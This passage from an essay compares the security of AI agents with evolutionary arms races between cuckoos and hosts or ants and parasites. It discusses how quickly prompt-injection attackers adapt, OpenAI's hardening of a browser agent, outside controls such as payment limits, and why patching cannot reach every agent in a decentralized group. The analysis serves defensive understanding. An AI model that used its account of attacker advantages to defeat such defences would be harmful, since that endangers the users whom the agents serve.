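In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote programs, simpler than AI agents, that fought for control of a simulated computer. Each new program competed against all its predecessors. The programs became better against opponents in general, and separate runs produced programs that behaved increasingly alike. If AI defences converge in the same way, agents from different developers might come to share weaknesses, though the experiment did not test this.

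### Speed, design and central patches

The cuckoo finches' eggs changed slightly in fifty years, while Kurakin and colleagues' attackers needed at most 320 attempts. Such fast change favours whichever side can test the other's latest move first. An attacker who can query a released agent has the advantage until its developer responds, but a developer who finds the attack first can fix the weakness before anyone is harmed. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's use of this approach with its browser agent. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red private so that attackers cannot use it.

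Attackers also lose far less than cuckoos do when they fail. Limiting the number of attempts would make each failure matter more, except for an attacker who practises on a private copy of the model.

Attackers who know how a defence works can design an attack on its weak point. Defenders benefit most from deliberate design when they change the system around the model. Evolution has to build on what a host already has, but an engineer can add a rule that blocks large payments whether or not a mimic has fooled the agent. In 2026 tests, such outside controls gave more encouraging results than models defending themselves, although attackers have not tried nearly as hard to break the outside controls.

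Central patches favour defenders because one update can reach every agent that runs a shared model, whereas resistance in ants spreads through offspring and may fade as colonies interbreed. But no single operator can make every member of a decentralized group update. Some members may run older models, or open models on their own machines, and an attacker needs only one agent that lacks the update.
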